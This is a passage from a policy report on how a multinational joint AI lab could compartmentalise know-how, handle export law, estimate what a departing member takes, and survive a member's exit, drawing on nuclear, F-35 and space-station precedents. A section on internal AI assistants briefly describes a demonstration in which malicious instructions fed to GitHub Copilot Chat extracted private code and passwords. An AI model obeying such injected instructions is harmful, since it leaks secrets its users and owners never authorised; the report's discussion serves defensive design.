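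| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the attack | How the organisation separates its know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | No special separation |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Teams share secrets only with colleagues who need them |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, with lists that software enforces |
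| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

The study recommends role-based access at level 2 and further controls at higher levels. At level 3, the organisation also monitors what moves between compartments and bans personal devices from AI research. At level 4, it requires two people to be present before anyone can open the most sensitive material, and it restricts foreign travel.

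A member state doesn't fit neatly into this scale. The study includes the threat of "candidate placement", in which a hostile state trains its own people to win sensitive jobs. A member of a joint lab may nominate staff openly and can recall them later. Level 4 would limit each such person to one area of know-how, but the member may have a hundred of them spread across the lab. The cap addresses this problem, which RAND's levels don't cover because they treat the organisation and its attacker as different parties.

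### A data researcher's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented company. Its training team has found a recipe that reaches a given level of ability with much less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the data team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so her team can decide what to collect next.

With no controls, she asks a colleague for the recipe on the company's chat system. He pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company has secure accounts and encrypted messages, but any employee can still open the training team's files, so she reads the recipe there.

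Under Level 2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. She doesn't need the recipe itself to choose data, and an attacker who takes over her account can't get it from her files. But this depends on managers' good judgement, since no software prevents the head of the training team from sending everything.

At level 3, each team's work has a codeword. Someone cleared for the training compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it to Dr. Chen over a monitored channel. The system raises an alert because this is the first transfer it has recorded between these two compartments. At level 4, two people from the training compartment must approve the request. Her copy contains a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked, and her computer restricts the export of any document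 she bases on it.

Finally, at level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe and can't contact them. An administrative office that sees no technical content passes on her question. Two researchers write the answer inside a secure building, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point.

The level 2 summary already answers her question. The later levels mainly make it harder to get anything more, and they make her wait longer. For a joint lab, level 2 may be a sensible default for requests between teams, with level 3 for compartments whose contents would help a departing member most.

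Mixed teams would weaken some of these protections. Dr. Chen may have a compatriot on the training team, and the two may share a language, a former university and an employer back home. Keeping names secret at level 5 would be especially hard, because a government that nominates people to the lab will probably know what they work on.

### Why mixed teams can't reach the highest level

A fully mixed team can't meet RAND's level 5, which restricts access to people within "a single national clearance regime", meaning one country's system for vetting people who handle secrets. The study gives cleared US persons as an example. Level 5 rules out routine sharing with foreign governments or staff who are foreign nationals, and from any one country's point of view, most of a joint lab's owners and staff are foreign.

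The members could recognise each other's clearances, as allies sometimes do, or create one vetting office for the whole lab. Either might produce equally careful checks, but the lab would still fall below level 5 as the study describes it, because several states would still have leverage over people with access. A national module could meet the requirement for its own recipe if its owner had strong enough vetting and could find enough cleared researchers.

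This is less damaging to mixed teams than it sounds, because the study leaves each organisation to decide which know-how needs which level. Level 5 would also ban remote work and might require staff to live on site, which few researchers with other offers would accept. A lab could run mixed teams at level 3 or 4 and accept the risk of losing secrets to a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. If the members can't accept that risk for a handful of compartments, they would have to give those compartments to one member's nationals.

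### When showing a colleague a file is an export

American export law can bring nationality back into role assignment even if the lab wants to ignore it. The Code of Federal Regulations, as checked in February 2026, treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under the Code's *Release* section, a release can be a conversation, an email or a chance to inspect something that reveals the technology. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, warns employers that routine access at work can require a licence even if no information leaves the country.

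The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which machines run, according to the text from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. It might therefore not cover a mix planner who received the filters only as a compiled program, but it would cover a filter engineer. According to the bureau's *Deemed exports* page, the rule doesn't apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents. A release also needs a licence only if sending the same technology to the recipient's country would need one, so an American firm can show a Canadian engineer anything it could send to Canada without a licence.

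A lab outside the United States would still face some of these restrictions. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Re-Exports* explains that a related rule covers releases of controlled technology outside the country, and that giving a foreign person remote access to it may count as a release. In the five-member lab, the training systems stage would be the most exposed to this rule, because its staff may need confidential technical details from American chip and software suppliers.

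The lab can handle this with a second check. Sandhu and colleagues note that role-based access can work alongside other controls, with the system opening a file only if all of them allow it. The first check is whether the person's job requires the file, and the second is whether someone of that nationality may legally see it. People who fail only the second will know they were refused because of their nationality, and they and their governments may resent it.

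Export rules can also make the floor impossible to meet. If only nationals of B and C can lawfully see a compartment, its holding count can't reach three. The lab should apply for licences before it settles the lists. If a licence looks unlikely, it should look for technology without the restriction.

People with several passports complicate both the law and the lab's own rules. Under the deemed-export rule above, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts, whereas US arms-export rules count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets the two tests side by side. A joint lab could use both approaches. It would count a dual national towards the cap for every member whose citizenship they hold, because either government might call on them, but only once towards the floor, because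 one person can't replace two.

### BigScience

International teams have already built a large language model together. BigScience, a research project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, began in May 2021 and released its model, BLOOM, in July 2022. More than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries signed up, many of them as volunteers. They joined working groups on subjects such as data sourcing, model design, evaluation and legal questions. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, and its training text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The team trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris.

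The BLOOM project divided its work by subject instead of assigning stages to countries, which makes it the closest precedent for mixed teams in AI. It suggests that people of different nationalities and employers can build a model on this scale together. By 2026 BLOOM is a historical case, and a frontier lab would need a much larger and more tightly managed effort.

BigScience offers little evidence about access controls because it worked in the open. It published the weights, the code and detailed records of the training, so a participant who left took almost nothing that an outsider couldn't download. The project also had no member states that could recall their nationals, and one country provided its main computing. A joint frontier lab would need the same cooperation from people who can't always show each other their work.

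### AI assistants that read across compartments

An internal AI assistant can defeat role-based access if it can read more than the person using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a coding assistant with access to all of an organisation's code. When it suggests code to an engineer, some of that code may come from a compartment the engineer isn't allowed to open, so a leak can happen without anyone intending it. An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately. They cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers extracted code and passwords from private projects by feeding malicious instructions to GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant.

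If the assistant searches the lab's files to answer a question, the lab can make it search with the permissions of the person asking. One of B's mix planners would then get answers only from files that mix planners can open.

Training an assistant on those files is more dangerous. If the lab trains it on material from ten compartments, some of their content ends up in its weights, and a check on the user's permissions can't reliably keep that content out of the answers. The lab could train a general assistant only on material open to everyone, and a separate one for each sensitive compartment. This is consistent with RAND's level 2, which calls for a review before anyone uses sensitive know-how as training data and keeps the resulting model inside the same security boundary. In a joint lab, that boundary has to run around each compartment, because a boundary around the whole lab would let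 secrets pass from one team to another through an assistant.

Some AI systems now do long tasks without a person directing each step. Sandhu and colleagues allowed for something like this in 1996, when they wrote that a "user" in their model could be an autonomous agent. An agent should have its own account and roles, and the same forbidden combinations as a human user. It has no nationality, so the lab should count its compartments towards the coverage of every member whose nationals can give it instructions. If an agent can open 20 compartments that A's nationals don't know, and one of those nationals can question it freely, A's coverage could rise by 40 percentage points.

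As agents take over more of the work, fewer people will need access. A compartment with 20 people on its list might need only three, who set the goals and check the results. A shorter list makes the cap easier to meet and leaves fewer people who could reveal the secret, but it also makes the floor harder to meet, because two researchers with one passport each can't represent three members. The lab could add a third person just to satisfy the rule, but someone who only watches agents work may not learn enough to take over.

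More of the recipe would also end up in files, because agents can record every experiment and the reasons for it. The lab could revoke access to more of the recipe as a result. But a complete record is much easier to copy than knowledge scattered across the memories of 20 engineers, so the lab would have to guard the logs as carefully as the weights.

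## Estimating what a departing member takes with it

Whether the recipe is in agents' logs or in engineers' memories, the lab can estimate what a departing member would take using a table with a row for every compartment, a column for every member, and a mark wherever a member's nationals know what is in a compartment. The lab should fill it in long before any member threatens to leave, because a government planning its exit has good reason to understate what its people know.

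### Filling in the table

The lab starts with the rows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort know-how into techniques for training a model, for improving it afterwards, and for running it faster, more cheaply or with better results. The last group doesn't fit neatly into any of the five stages, so a lab that lists its compartments by stage could easily miss it. The lab also has to add its own rows for evaluation, because the RAND study has no category for it.

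Each row then needs a weight for its value. The RAND study doesn't measure how much damage stealing a particular idea would do, so the lab needs its own scale. One workable measure is the number of months a competent team would need to re-create the compartment without help. A technique that outsiders can work out from the released model should get a low weight, since any competitor could have it too. A technique that works on many kinds of model should get a high weight, because the departing member can use it in whatever it builds next.

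Values also fall with time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a member that left with a recipe and never improved it would need nearly three times as much computing as its competitors after a year. The lab should therefore revise the weights at least once a year. Several members should score each row independently, because an owner may exaggerate the value of its own stage for prestige or understate it to avoid restrictions.

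The marks come from the lab's permanent record of who has been on each list, with a note of who has done the work. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a 1930s example that shows why the note matters. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, its machine for smashing atoms, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without somebody who had worked there. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. One person who has done the work may therefore be enough to carry a compartment's knowledge home, even where ten people who have only read about it might not be.

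The lab then lists the files each member hosts or has received, including backups. A member's coverage is the total value of the compartments its nationals know, divided by the total value of all compartments. Coverage is closer to a maximum than a forecast, because some nationals will resign and stay rather than go home, and others will have forgotten much of what they read.

Finally, the lab asks whether the departing member has the chips, data and engineers to use what it knows. The lab should note these resources next to the coverage figure but should not lower the figure when they are missing, because a member that lacks chips today could buy them later or take its know-how to a richer partner.

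### The two designs in numbers

Each module owner in the five-member lab has the same coverage, 10 of 50 compartments (20%), but the members are much less equal in files, as this illustrative table shows.

| Departing member | Coverage | Files it probably holds |
|---|---|---|
| A (data) | 20% | The dataset and the text it threw out |
| B (training systems) | 20% | The cluster software and any unencrypted files on the cluster |
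| C (pretraining) | 20% | The dataset and every checkpoint from pretraining |
| D (post-training) | 20% | Expert examples, plus the base checkpoint and finished model unless C kept them behind a service |
| E (evaluation) | 20% | Test questions and results, but no model if it tested through a service |

With enough chips, C could run a model soon after leaving, and so could D if it had received the files. E would have to start with someone else's model.

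For mixed teams, suppose that the lab sets no limits and that each person knows one compartment, chosen at random from the ten in their stage. The chance that a person does not know a given compartment in their stage is then 0.9. Member A has 20 nationals in each stage, so the chance that none of them knows a given compartment is 0.9^20, or about 12%. On average, A therefore knows about 88% of the compartments, or about 44 of the 50.

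Reducing the headcount lowers this figure only slowly. With ten nationals per stage instead of 20, A would still know 65%, and with about five it would know 41%. If each of the 20 knew two compartments instead of one, coverage would rise to nearly 99%. Real staff also don't learn at random. The figure rises when friends talk about their work over lunch, and falls when a manager puts all of A's nationals on the same few problems.

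### A rule that binds both designs

Coverage and holding counts come from the same table, so the lab can't choose them independently. Put a 1 in each cell where a member's nationals know the compartment and a 0 everywhere else. Adding up the columns gives the number of compartments each member knows, and adding up the rows gives each compartment's holding count. Both methods count the same ones, so the totals must match:

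number of members × number of compartments × average coverage = number of compartments × average holding count

Dividing both sides by the number of members and the number of compartments gives the rule:

average coverage = average holding count ÷ number of members

With modules, each compartment is known to only one of the five members, so average coverage is 1/5, or 20%. With unrestricted mixed teams, average coverage is 88%, so an average of 4.4 members know each compartment.

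To be sure of keeping every compartment when any one member leaves, the lab needs nationals of at least two members to know each compartment. With five members, average coverage must therefore be at least 2/5, or 40%. With ten, the minimum is 2/10, or 20%, so a lab with more members can protect itself against one departure while telling each member less. To survive any two departures at once, a lab needs nationals of at least three members to know each compartment, which raises the minimum to 60% with five members and 30% with ten.

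Both designs can reach the 40% minimum. In a modular lab, each owner's nationals could also learn the next member's stage, so that A knows data and training systems, B knows training systems and pretraining, and so on round to E. In mixed teams, the lab could give each compartment to one pair of members. Five members form ten pairs, and each stage has ten compartments, so every pair gets one compartment per stage. Each member belongs to four pairs, so it knows four compartments in every stage, or 20 of the 50. Unrestricted mixing more than doubles the share each member knows, and the only benefit is protection against several departures at once.

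If any two members leave together under the paired design, they know 35 compartments between them, and the lab loses the five that only they knew. In the modular version, if A and B leave, they know three stages between them, and the lab loses all its knowledge of training systems. If A and C leave instead, they know four stages, but the lab loses nothing. Pairs therefore suit a lab better than modules with backups, unless it can predict which members might leave together.

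The rule limits only the members' average coverage. A lab could let A learn all 50 compartments as a universal backup and divide the same 50 among the other four members. A would then cover 100% of the compartments and the others about 25% each, which still averages 40%. This would protect the lab well against the departure of any member except A.

### Unequal values and escrow

The rule still holds if some compartments are worth more than others. Each 1 in the table becomes the compartment's value, so a compartment worth v that h members know adds v × h to the total. Average coverage by value is then the average holding count, weighted by value, divided by the number of members. If every holding count is at least two, the weighted average is also at least two, whatever the weights, so the minimum average coverage remains 40%.

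Unequal compartment values make it harder to treat members alike. Suppose one compartment is worth as much as the other 49 together. Two members have to know it, so each has a coverage of at least 50%, and no assignment can meet a 40% cap.

Escrow can lower the minimum, because a neutral holder can take the place of the second member. This works only for compartments that staff can document well enough for a stranger to get the method working from the files. If 30 of the 50 compartments met that standard, those 30 would need one member each and the other 20 would need two. The smallest possible number of ones in the table would fall from 100 to 70, and minimum average coverage from 40% to 28%.

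In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie gives reasons to doubt that documents will be enough. He and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers, one of whom had tried to put the field's knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. Others thought a new designer needed five years to become useful. MacKenzie warns that some of the designers were fighting a ban on nuclear tests and had an interest in making their skills sound irreplaceable.

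His other evidence is the Livermore laboratory, founded in California in 1952. Its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had already written, but their first two bombs fizzled. Livermore had deliberately tried a different design, though, so the fizzles may not show that documents are insufficient.

Methods also become easier to write down as they mature. Dennis describes an early technique for copying DNA that worked only for technicians with "golden hands" until manufacturers built it into a machine that any laboratory could buy. A frontier lab's most valuable methods are usually its newest, so escrow will probably protect them least.

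### A whole stage or a slice of every stage

A module owner and a member of a mixed team can leave with the same coverage but very different knowledge. Which one gains more depends on what it wants to do next. As an illustration, suppose a team needs one month to re-create each missing compartment and can work on only one at a time.

| What the leaver knows | Coverage | Months with one team per stage | Months with a single team |
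|---|---|---|---|
| One whole stage | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Two compartments in every stage | 20% | 8 | 40 |
| Two whole stages | 40% | 10 | 30 |
| Four compartments in every stage | 40% | 6 | 30 |

A departing member with five teams can work on all five stages in parallel, but it can't finish until the slowest stage is ready. Knowing one whole stage doesn't shorten the other four, whereas knowing part of every stage shortens all five. If the member has only one team, the total amount of work determines when it finishes, so it doesn't matter whether its knowledge covers one stage or is spread across all five.

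The slice loses its advantage if a stage works only as a whole. Two of the ten compartments in pretraining may be nearly worthless without the other eight, the complementarity Baldwin and Henkel describe. A whole stage is also better for a departing member that can get the rest elsewhere. If D leaves with everything about post-training, it can apply its methods to an open model and skip pretraining. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques for improving a finished model cost relatively little to use and could let even small teams improve public models.

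Mixed teams are the greater risk if the departing member wants to build a complete rival lab and can afford to staff it, but national modules are riskier if the member plans to specialise or to join another group that already has the stages it lacks.

### Britain's bomb after 1946

Britain's first atomic bomb is a rough test of these ideas, because British scientists joined an American-led project in wartime and later had to build a bomb on their own. Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, counts 19 British scientists at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and about 35 at Berkeley, who worked on separating uranium. Those at Los Alamos joined existing teams, and six of them became heads of joint groups. But none of the 19 worked in the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy.

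The British also saw almost nothing of Hanford, where reactors made the plutonium. James Chadwick, the head of the mission, visited it once, according to *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), although his colleagues learned much about plutonium through their work at Los Alamos. In a coverage table, Britain would have had many marks under bomb design and very few under plutonium production. It needed few people to get the bomb design marks. By MacKenzie's figures, the 19 British scientists were less than 1% of the technical staff at Los Alamos, which grew to about 3,000.

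An American law of August 1946 ended technical cooperation with Britain. *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (Piccolo, 2023) recounts that British scientists could no longer read even their own reports. The last of them left in April 1947, but they took what they remembered with them. William Penney, who had worked on explosives and blast effects at Los Alamos, led the design of the British bomb, and his team followed the American plutonium bomb as closely as it could.

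| Part of the work | What the British had seen | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Worked in joint groups at Los Alamos | Design close to the American one; first shaped explosives delivered in 1952 |
| Reactors | Almost nothing at Hanford, but they designed reactors at a joint laboratory in Montreal | Two large reactors started in 1950 and 1951, but faulty calculations reduced their output |
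| Extracting plutonium from used fuel | Developed their own process in Montreal on a tiny sample | Plant started in February 1952 and beat its targets for 12 years |
| Plutonium metal | Excluded from the Los Alamos groups | First piece, cast in March 1952, was too impure for a bomb |

Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* dates Britain's first plans for making plutonium to September 1945 and the secret decision to build a bomb to January 1947. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952, five years and nine months after that decision. Penney received his first plutonium only in June 1952, and needed extraordinary measures to get enough for a bomb by August. This fits the idea that the least familiar stage determines how long the project takes, though some of the explosives also arrived late. Even in bomb design, where Britain knew most, Penney first asked for about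 220 staff and by mid-1948 needed nearly 500.

Britain also still got some information from the United States. In 1948 an American reactor expert, Walter Zinn, visited and explained how radiation affects graphite, the main material in the British reactor cores, so the British had to change the layout of blocks they were already machining. They might have learned this years earlier if they had had a few people at Hanford.

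The time saved by the wartime work is hard to estimate. Fakley says nobody disputes that Britain benefited considerably, but he worked for the British defence ministry, and Penney himself edited the article. MacKenzie's comparison of national programmes suggests a smaller benefit. The Soviet Union took four years, from 1945 to 1949, without any staff from the American project. It worked from a diagram and description supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission who spied for Moscow. France took five years, from 1955 to 1960, without experienced staff and without trying to copy an existing design.

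Stalin gave the Soviet programme the highest priority, while Britain was nearly bankrupt, so we can't conclude from the dates that experienced people were useless. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet team, said his staff still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments despite having the documents. The documents did give them the confidence to try fewer approaches at once. Dennis concludes that a lack of hands-on knowledge slows a weapons programme but is unlikely to stop it.

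A member leaving an AI lab could move much faster than Britain did. It would need chips instead of plutonium, and might already own them. With a checkpoint, it could skip the most expensive part of the work. But a member that moved slowly would lose more than Britain did. At the rate in the RAND study, the computing needed for a given result would fall by a factor of several hundred over five years and nine months, so most of what the member took would be out of date.

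### People the table misses

Fuchs was a German refugee working for Britain, and his knowledge ended up in Moscow. A table that sorted knowledge by nationality would have listed his under Britain or perhaps Germany, but not the Soviet Union.

Relying on news reports, Dennis writes that Pakistan appears to have learned how to enrich uranium through A. Q. Khan's work at Urenco, a company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. Khan went on to become a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan was not a partner in Urenco, so a table with columns only for the three partners would have shown no leakage to it. A joint lab should add a column for every state whose nationals work at the lab or its suppliers.

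Other reports that Dennis cites suggest that China gave Pakistan plans for a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. He thinks this did little to speed up the programme, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the bomb. The two episodes suggest that one trained person can be worth more than a set of plans. But the evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't separate what Khan remembered from any papers he may have had.

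A single person can raise a member's coverage most in a modular lab. Suppose one of A's nationals spends a year as a liaison officer in C's module and learns four of its compartments. A's coverage rises from 20% to 28%, even though its other 99 people have learned nothing new. In an unrestricted mixed team, one more national who learned a random compartment would add only about a quarter of a percentage point, because someone else from A would probably know it already. A modular lab therefore has to keep a close record of its visitors, liaison officers and contractors, even though they may be few of the people on site.

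## Keeping the lab running when one member stops

A departing member also takes whatever it supplied, such as its staff, its buildings or its government's permission. And a member can stop the lab without leaving it, by running out of money or issuing an order for reasons unrelated to the lab. The members should therefore look for choke points while they are still on good terms.

### The choke-point audit

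The audit starts with a list of everything the lab can't work without, including stages, sites, cryptographic keys and licences. For each item, the lab writes down who can withhold it, how long a replacement would take and how long the others could carry on without it. If C stopped pretraining, for example, D's staff could keep improving the last base checkpoint for a while. The length of the halt is then:

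halt = replacement time − notice − time the lab can work without the item

If the result is negative, work never stops. Advance notice shortens the halt because the lab can start on the replacement before it loses the original.

The table applies this to the five-member lab under national modules. The times are invented, and the last column assumes the lab gets no notice.

| Item | Who can withhold it | Months to replace it | Months the lab can work without it | Halt in months |
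|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data staff | A | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Training systems staff | B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Pretraining staff | C | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Post-training staff | D | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Evaluation staff | E | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Main data centre | B, as host | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Key to the weights | Whoever holds it | No replacement without a copy | 0 | No limit |
| Licence for the chips' software | The supplier's government | 24 | 6 | 18 |

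B supplies both the staff and the data centre. If it leaves, the lab can replace them at the same time, so the halt lasts 18 months rather than 27.

The audit should cover more than formal ownership. A data centre also needs a grid connection, permits and a company that repairs the chips, and any of these may depend on a government outside the lab. A drill will reveal dependencies missing from the list. For example, the lab could work for a week without one member's staff or site, and might discover that only B's administrators know how to restore the backups.

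### What mixed teams leave in place

Mixed teams remove the first five rows of the table, provided that nationals of at least two members know every compartment.

The last three rows do not change. The data centre is still in one country, draws power from its grid and is subject to its courts. B could seize the machines or refuse visas to the foreign staff. It could also use its export law, as the United States did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

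Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order, which arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers the same day, including Americans, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but disputed how serious this was.

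*Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the directive's legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, which also contain the deemed-export rule. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks, even on partners' cloud services (NDTV Profit, 2026, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*). On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

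Leicht thinks officials were responding to a domestic cybersecurity concern and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, without seriously considering the effect on allies. If he is right, good relations with a host state offer a joint lab limited protection, since the state may stop the lab while dealing with a problem at home.

Suppose B issued the same kind of order for the weights on its cluster. Under either design, 400 of the 500 staff would lose access. With national modules, the 100 who could continue would all be training systems engineers. With mixed teams, there would be 20 from each stage, so B would have the model and a small but complete lab. Mixed teams therefore make the lab less dependent on any one member's staff, but they can strengthen the host's position.

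Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A joint lab with a cap on coverage would already have the nationality records for this, so it could lock out foreigners without shutting down. This would suit B much better than it would suit the other members. They might prefer a rule suspending everyone's access whenever an order targets some members' nationals, so that B would also lose the model while its order was in force. B could still break this rule, but it couldn't do so secretly.

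### Replacing Turkey's F-35 parts

The F-35 is an American-led fighter aircraft programme in which partner countries make many of the parts. When Turkey decided to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system, the US Department of Defense (2019) gave it until 31 July to change course and said its own steps in response were reversible. Turkey took delivery in July, and the United States removed Turkey from the programme within days.

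When Turkey was removed from the F-35 programme, the Pentagon cut off Turkish staff sooner than Turkish suppliers. Turkish staff in the joint programme office lost their access immediately, and Turkish pilots and mechanics training in the United States had to leave by the end of July, according to AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019). But Turkish factories went on supplying parts. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, a May 2020 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the Pentagon planned to stop placing orders in March 2020 but to accept deliveries into 2022, partly to avoid delays and extra cost.

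Turkish companies made 1,005 parts for the F-35, and some had no other supplier. By December 2019, five months after Turkey's removal, the programme had found a new supplier for every part, although about 15 parts still had to reach the required rate of production. Getting the new suppliers working was slower. The main contractor expected it to take more than a year, and each supplier had to pass tests. By December 2020, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* of March 2021, 95% of the airframe parts had qualified but only 76% of the engine parts.

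The cost of setting up new suppliers is uncertain. The Pentagon first estimated $500 million to $600 million, according to Defense One's *Ejecting Turkey from the F-35 Effort* (2019). The programme later estimated $108 million, a figure GAO published in 2021, but had not yet negotiated the costs with the suppliers. Turkey stood to lose more, about $9 billion in future work according to Breaking Defense (2019), but still bought the Russian system.

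It is also hard to tell how much the removal delayed the aircraft. Before the Pentagon removed Turkey, parts shortages had risen from 875 a month in July 2018 to more than 8,000 a year later. The pandemic then disrupted many suppliers.

A joint lab could copy the split between access and deliveries. If A announced that it was leaving, the lab would close the accounts of A's nationals that day but keep accepting A's datasets for another year. The arrangement has a political drawback. A letter published by Senator Lankford's office criticized the wind-down as "neither disciplined nor punctual" and said it weakened the American message to Turkey. The arrangement also depends on the departing member being willing to keep delivering. Turkey had a reason to do so because its companies were still earning money.

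The aircraft's location also mattered. Those the manufacturer had already delivered to Turkey were still in the United States for training, and GAO reports that Turkey was receiving none of the material it had paid for. Similarly, a member that pays for a fifth of a joint lab's chips may have little control over them if they are in another country.

### Zvezda and NASA's backups

Zvezda, Russia's main module for the International Space Station, was the early crew's living quarters and provided life support, flight control and propulsion. Russia was also to send Progress cargo craft to push the station back up as its orbit decayed. Russia couldn't find the money to finish the module on time, though it didn't want to stop the project.

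Zvezda was originally scheduled to launch in April 1998. According to NASA, a Proton rocket launched it on 12 July 2000, 27 months late. Two failures of other Proton rockets added to the delay, according to SpaceRef. The first crew followed in October 2000.

NASA had been preparing for a Russian failure since early 1997, and GAO's *Space Station* (1999) describes its plan. NASA would spend about $261 million to build an Interim Control Module as a temporary substitute and to modify Zarya, an earlier module that Russia had built with American money. It would spend about $730 million more on a permanent way to raise the station's orbit, mainly a new Propulsion Module. It also paid the Russian space agency $60 million to finish its near-term work, in return for 4,000 hours of crew time and some storage space, and planned to pay another $100 million. The whole plan came to about $1.2 billion,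 and NASA moved $110 million out of the station's research budget to help pay for it.

NASA launched neither backup. Rau (2001) told Congress in *Testimony of Russell A. Rau, NASA Assistant Inspector General for Auditing* that NASA halted the Interim Control Module in October 2000, once Zvezda was in orbit, and cancelled the Propulsion Module in March 2001. The Propulsion Module's expected cost had also risen. NASA first relied on a contractor's quote, and by 1999 it expected to pay about $540 million. When it cancelled the project, it still needed an estimated $675 million to finish. NASA's inspector general concluded that the module was not cost-effective, according to SpaceNews, and found that NASA had started the design before planning the project properly.

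A backup can be worth paying for even if it is never used, as fire insurance is. NASA's backup, the Interim Control Module, may also have given it some leverage. In February 2000 NASA's head accused Russia of "dragging its feet", demanded a launch by the end of August and announced that the module would fly, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Russia launched Zvezda in July, but it isn't known whether the threat made the difference.

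Russia caused only part of the delay to the station. In FlightGlobal's *Zvezda has finally docked to the International Space Station*, programme manager Shaw admits that some American components, including the Destiny laboratory, wouldn't have been ready even if Zvezda had launched on time. Before blaming one member for a halt, a lab should check whether the other stages would have been ready for the missing part when it was due.

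### Europe's Mars rover

The European Space Agency (ESA) had planned to launch its Rosalind Franklin rover in September 2022 as part of ExoMars, a joint mission with Russia, which was providing the rocket and the landing platform. ESA suspended the cooperation on 17 March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and had to replace both the rocket and the platform, as SpaceNews reported at the time.

The rover itself was ready. Airbus had delivered it in 2019, according to ESA's *ExoMars Rosalind Franklin rover will have a European landing platform*. ESA now plans to launch it in 2028 and land it in 2030, so the split has delayed the launch by about six years. Part of that delay is because good opportunities to fly to Mars come only about every 26 months.

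Funding the replacements also took time. European governments decided in November 2022 to continue the mission. The main contract, worth €522 million, followed in April 2024, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA’s Mars Rover to Launch Aboard SpaceX Falcon Heavy in 2028* (2026). The contract also covers maintenance and upgrades of European equipment, so its value overstates the cost of replacing Russia's share.

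ESA saved time by giving up part of the mission. It explains that the new lander will only deliver the rover and let it drive off, instead of also serving as a scientific station. ESA also replaced one partner with NASA, which is to provide the launch, the braking engines and the radioactive heaters that keep the rover warm, so the mission still depends on a foreign government. Similarly, a joint lab that lost B's data centre could restart sooner by renting American computing, but it would then be subject to the export law that shut down Fable 5.

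### Comparing the remedies

Five remedies could shorten a halt, and each deals with a different kind of loss.

| Remedy | What it helps with | When it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second team | Loss of one member's staff | Both members with the knowledge leave, or the site closes | Staff time and wider access to secrets |
| Escrow | Loss of files and documents | Nobody left knows how to use them | Regular updates and another copy to guard |
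| Step-in rights | An owner that runs out of money or skill | The host state blocks entry | The owner gives up some control |
| Notice period | A planned exit | A sudden order or a war | Months of work alongside a member that is leaving |
| Spare capacity | Loss of a site | All sites depend on the same foreign licence | Chips, power and buildings |

A second team should come from a member other than the stage's owner and should do real work, such as running every fourth small experiment in pretraining. This work adds to the second member's coverage, so the lab has to count it towards the cap.

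Each member deposits its code, documents and checkpoints in escrow on a fixed schedule, with a holder outside the host state. The release conditions must not require the departing member's consent. Once a year, people from another member should try to restart a stage from the deposit alone, the only convincing test of whether it is complete. The lab should split the key to the weights into five shares, one per member, so that opening the file takes any three members and no single member can block access.

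A step-in right is a clause that lets the other members temporarily take over a stage or site if its owner stops running it. The contract has to specify what triggers the right, such as 30 days without a required delivery, and who pays. It should also transfer the contracts for power and repairs, because control of a building is of little use without them. NASA used a milder version of this idea when it paid Russia to finish its work and then checked the purchase orders and payments to see how the money was spent. That suited a partner that was willing but short of money. A step-in right won't get the other members into the site if B's government wants to keep them out, because its police control the gates.

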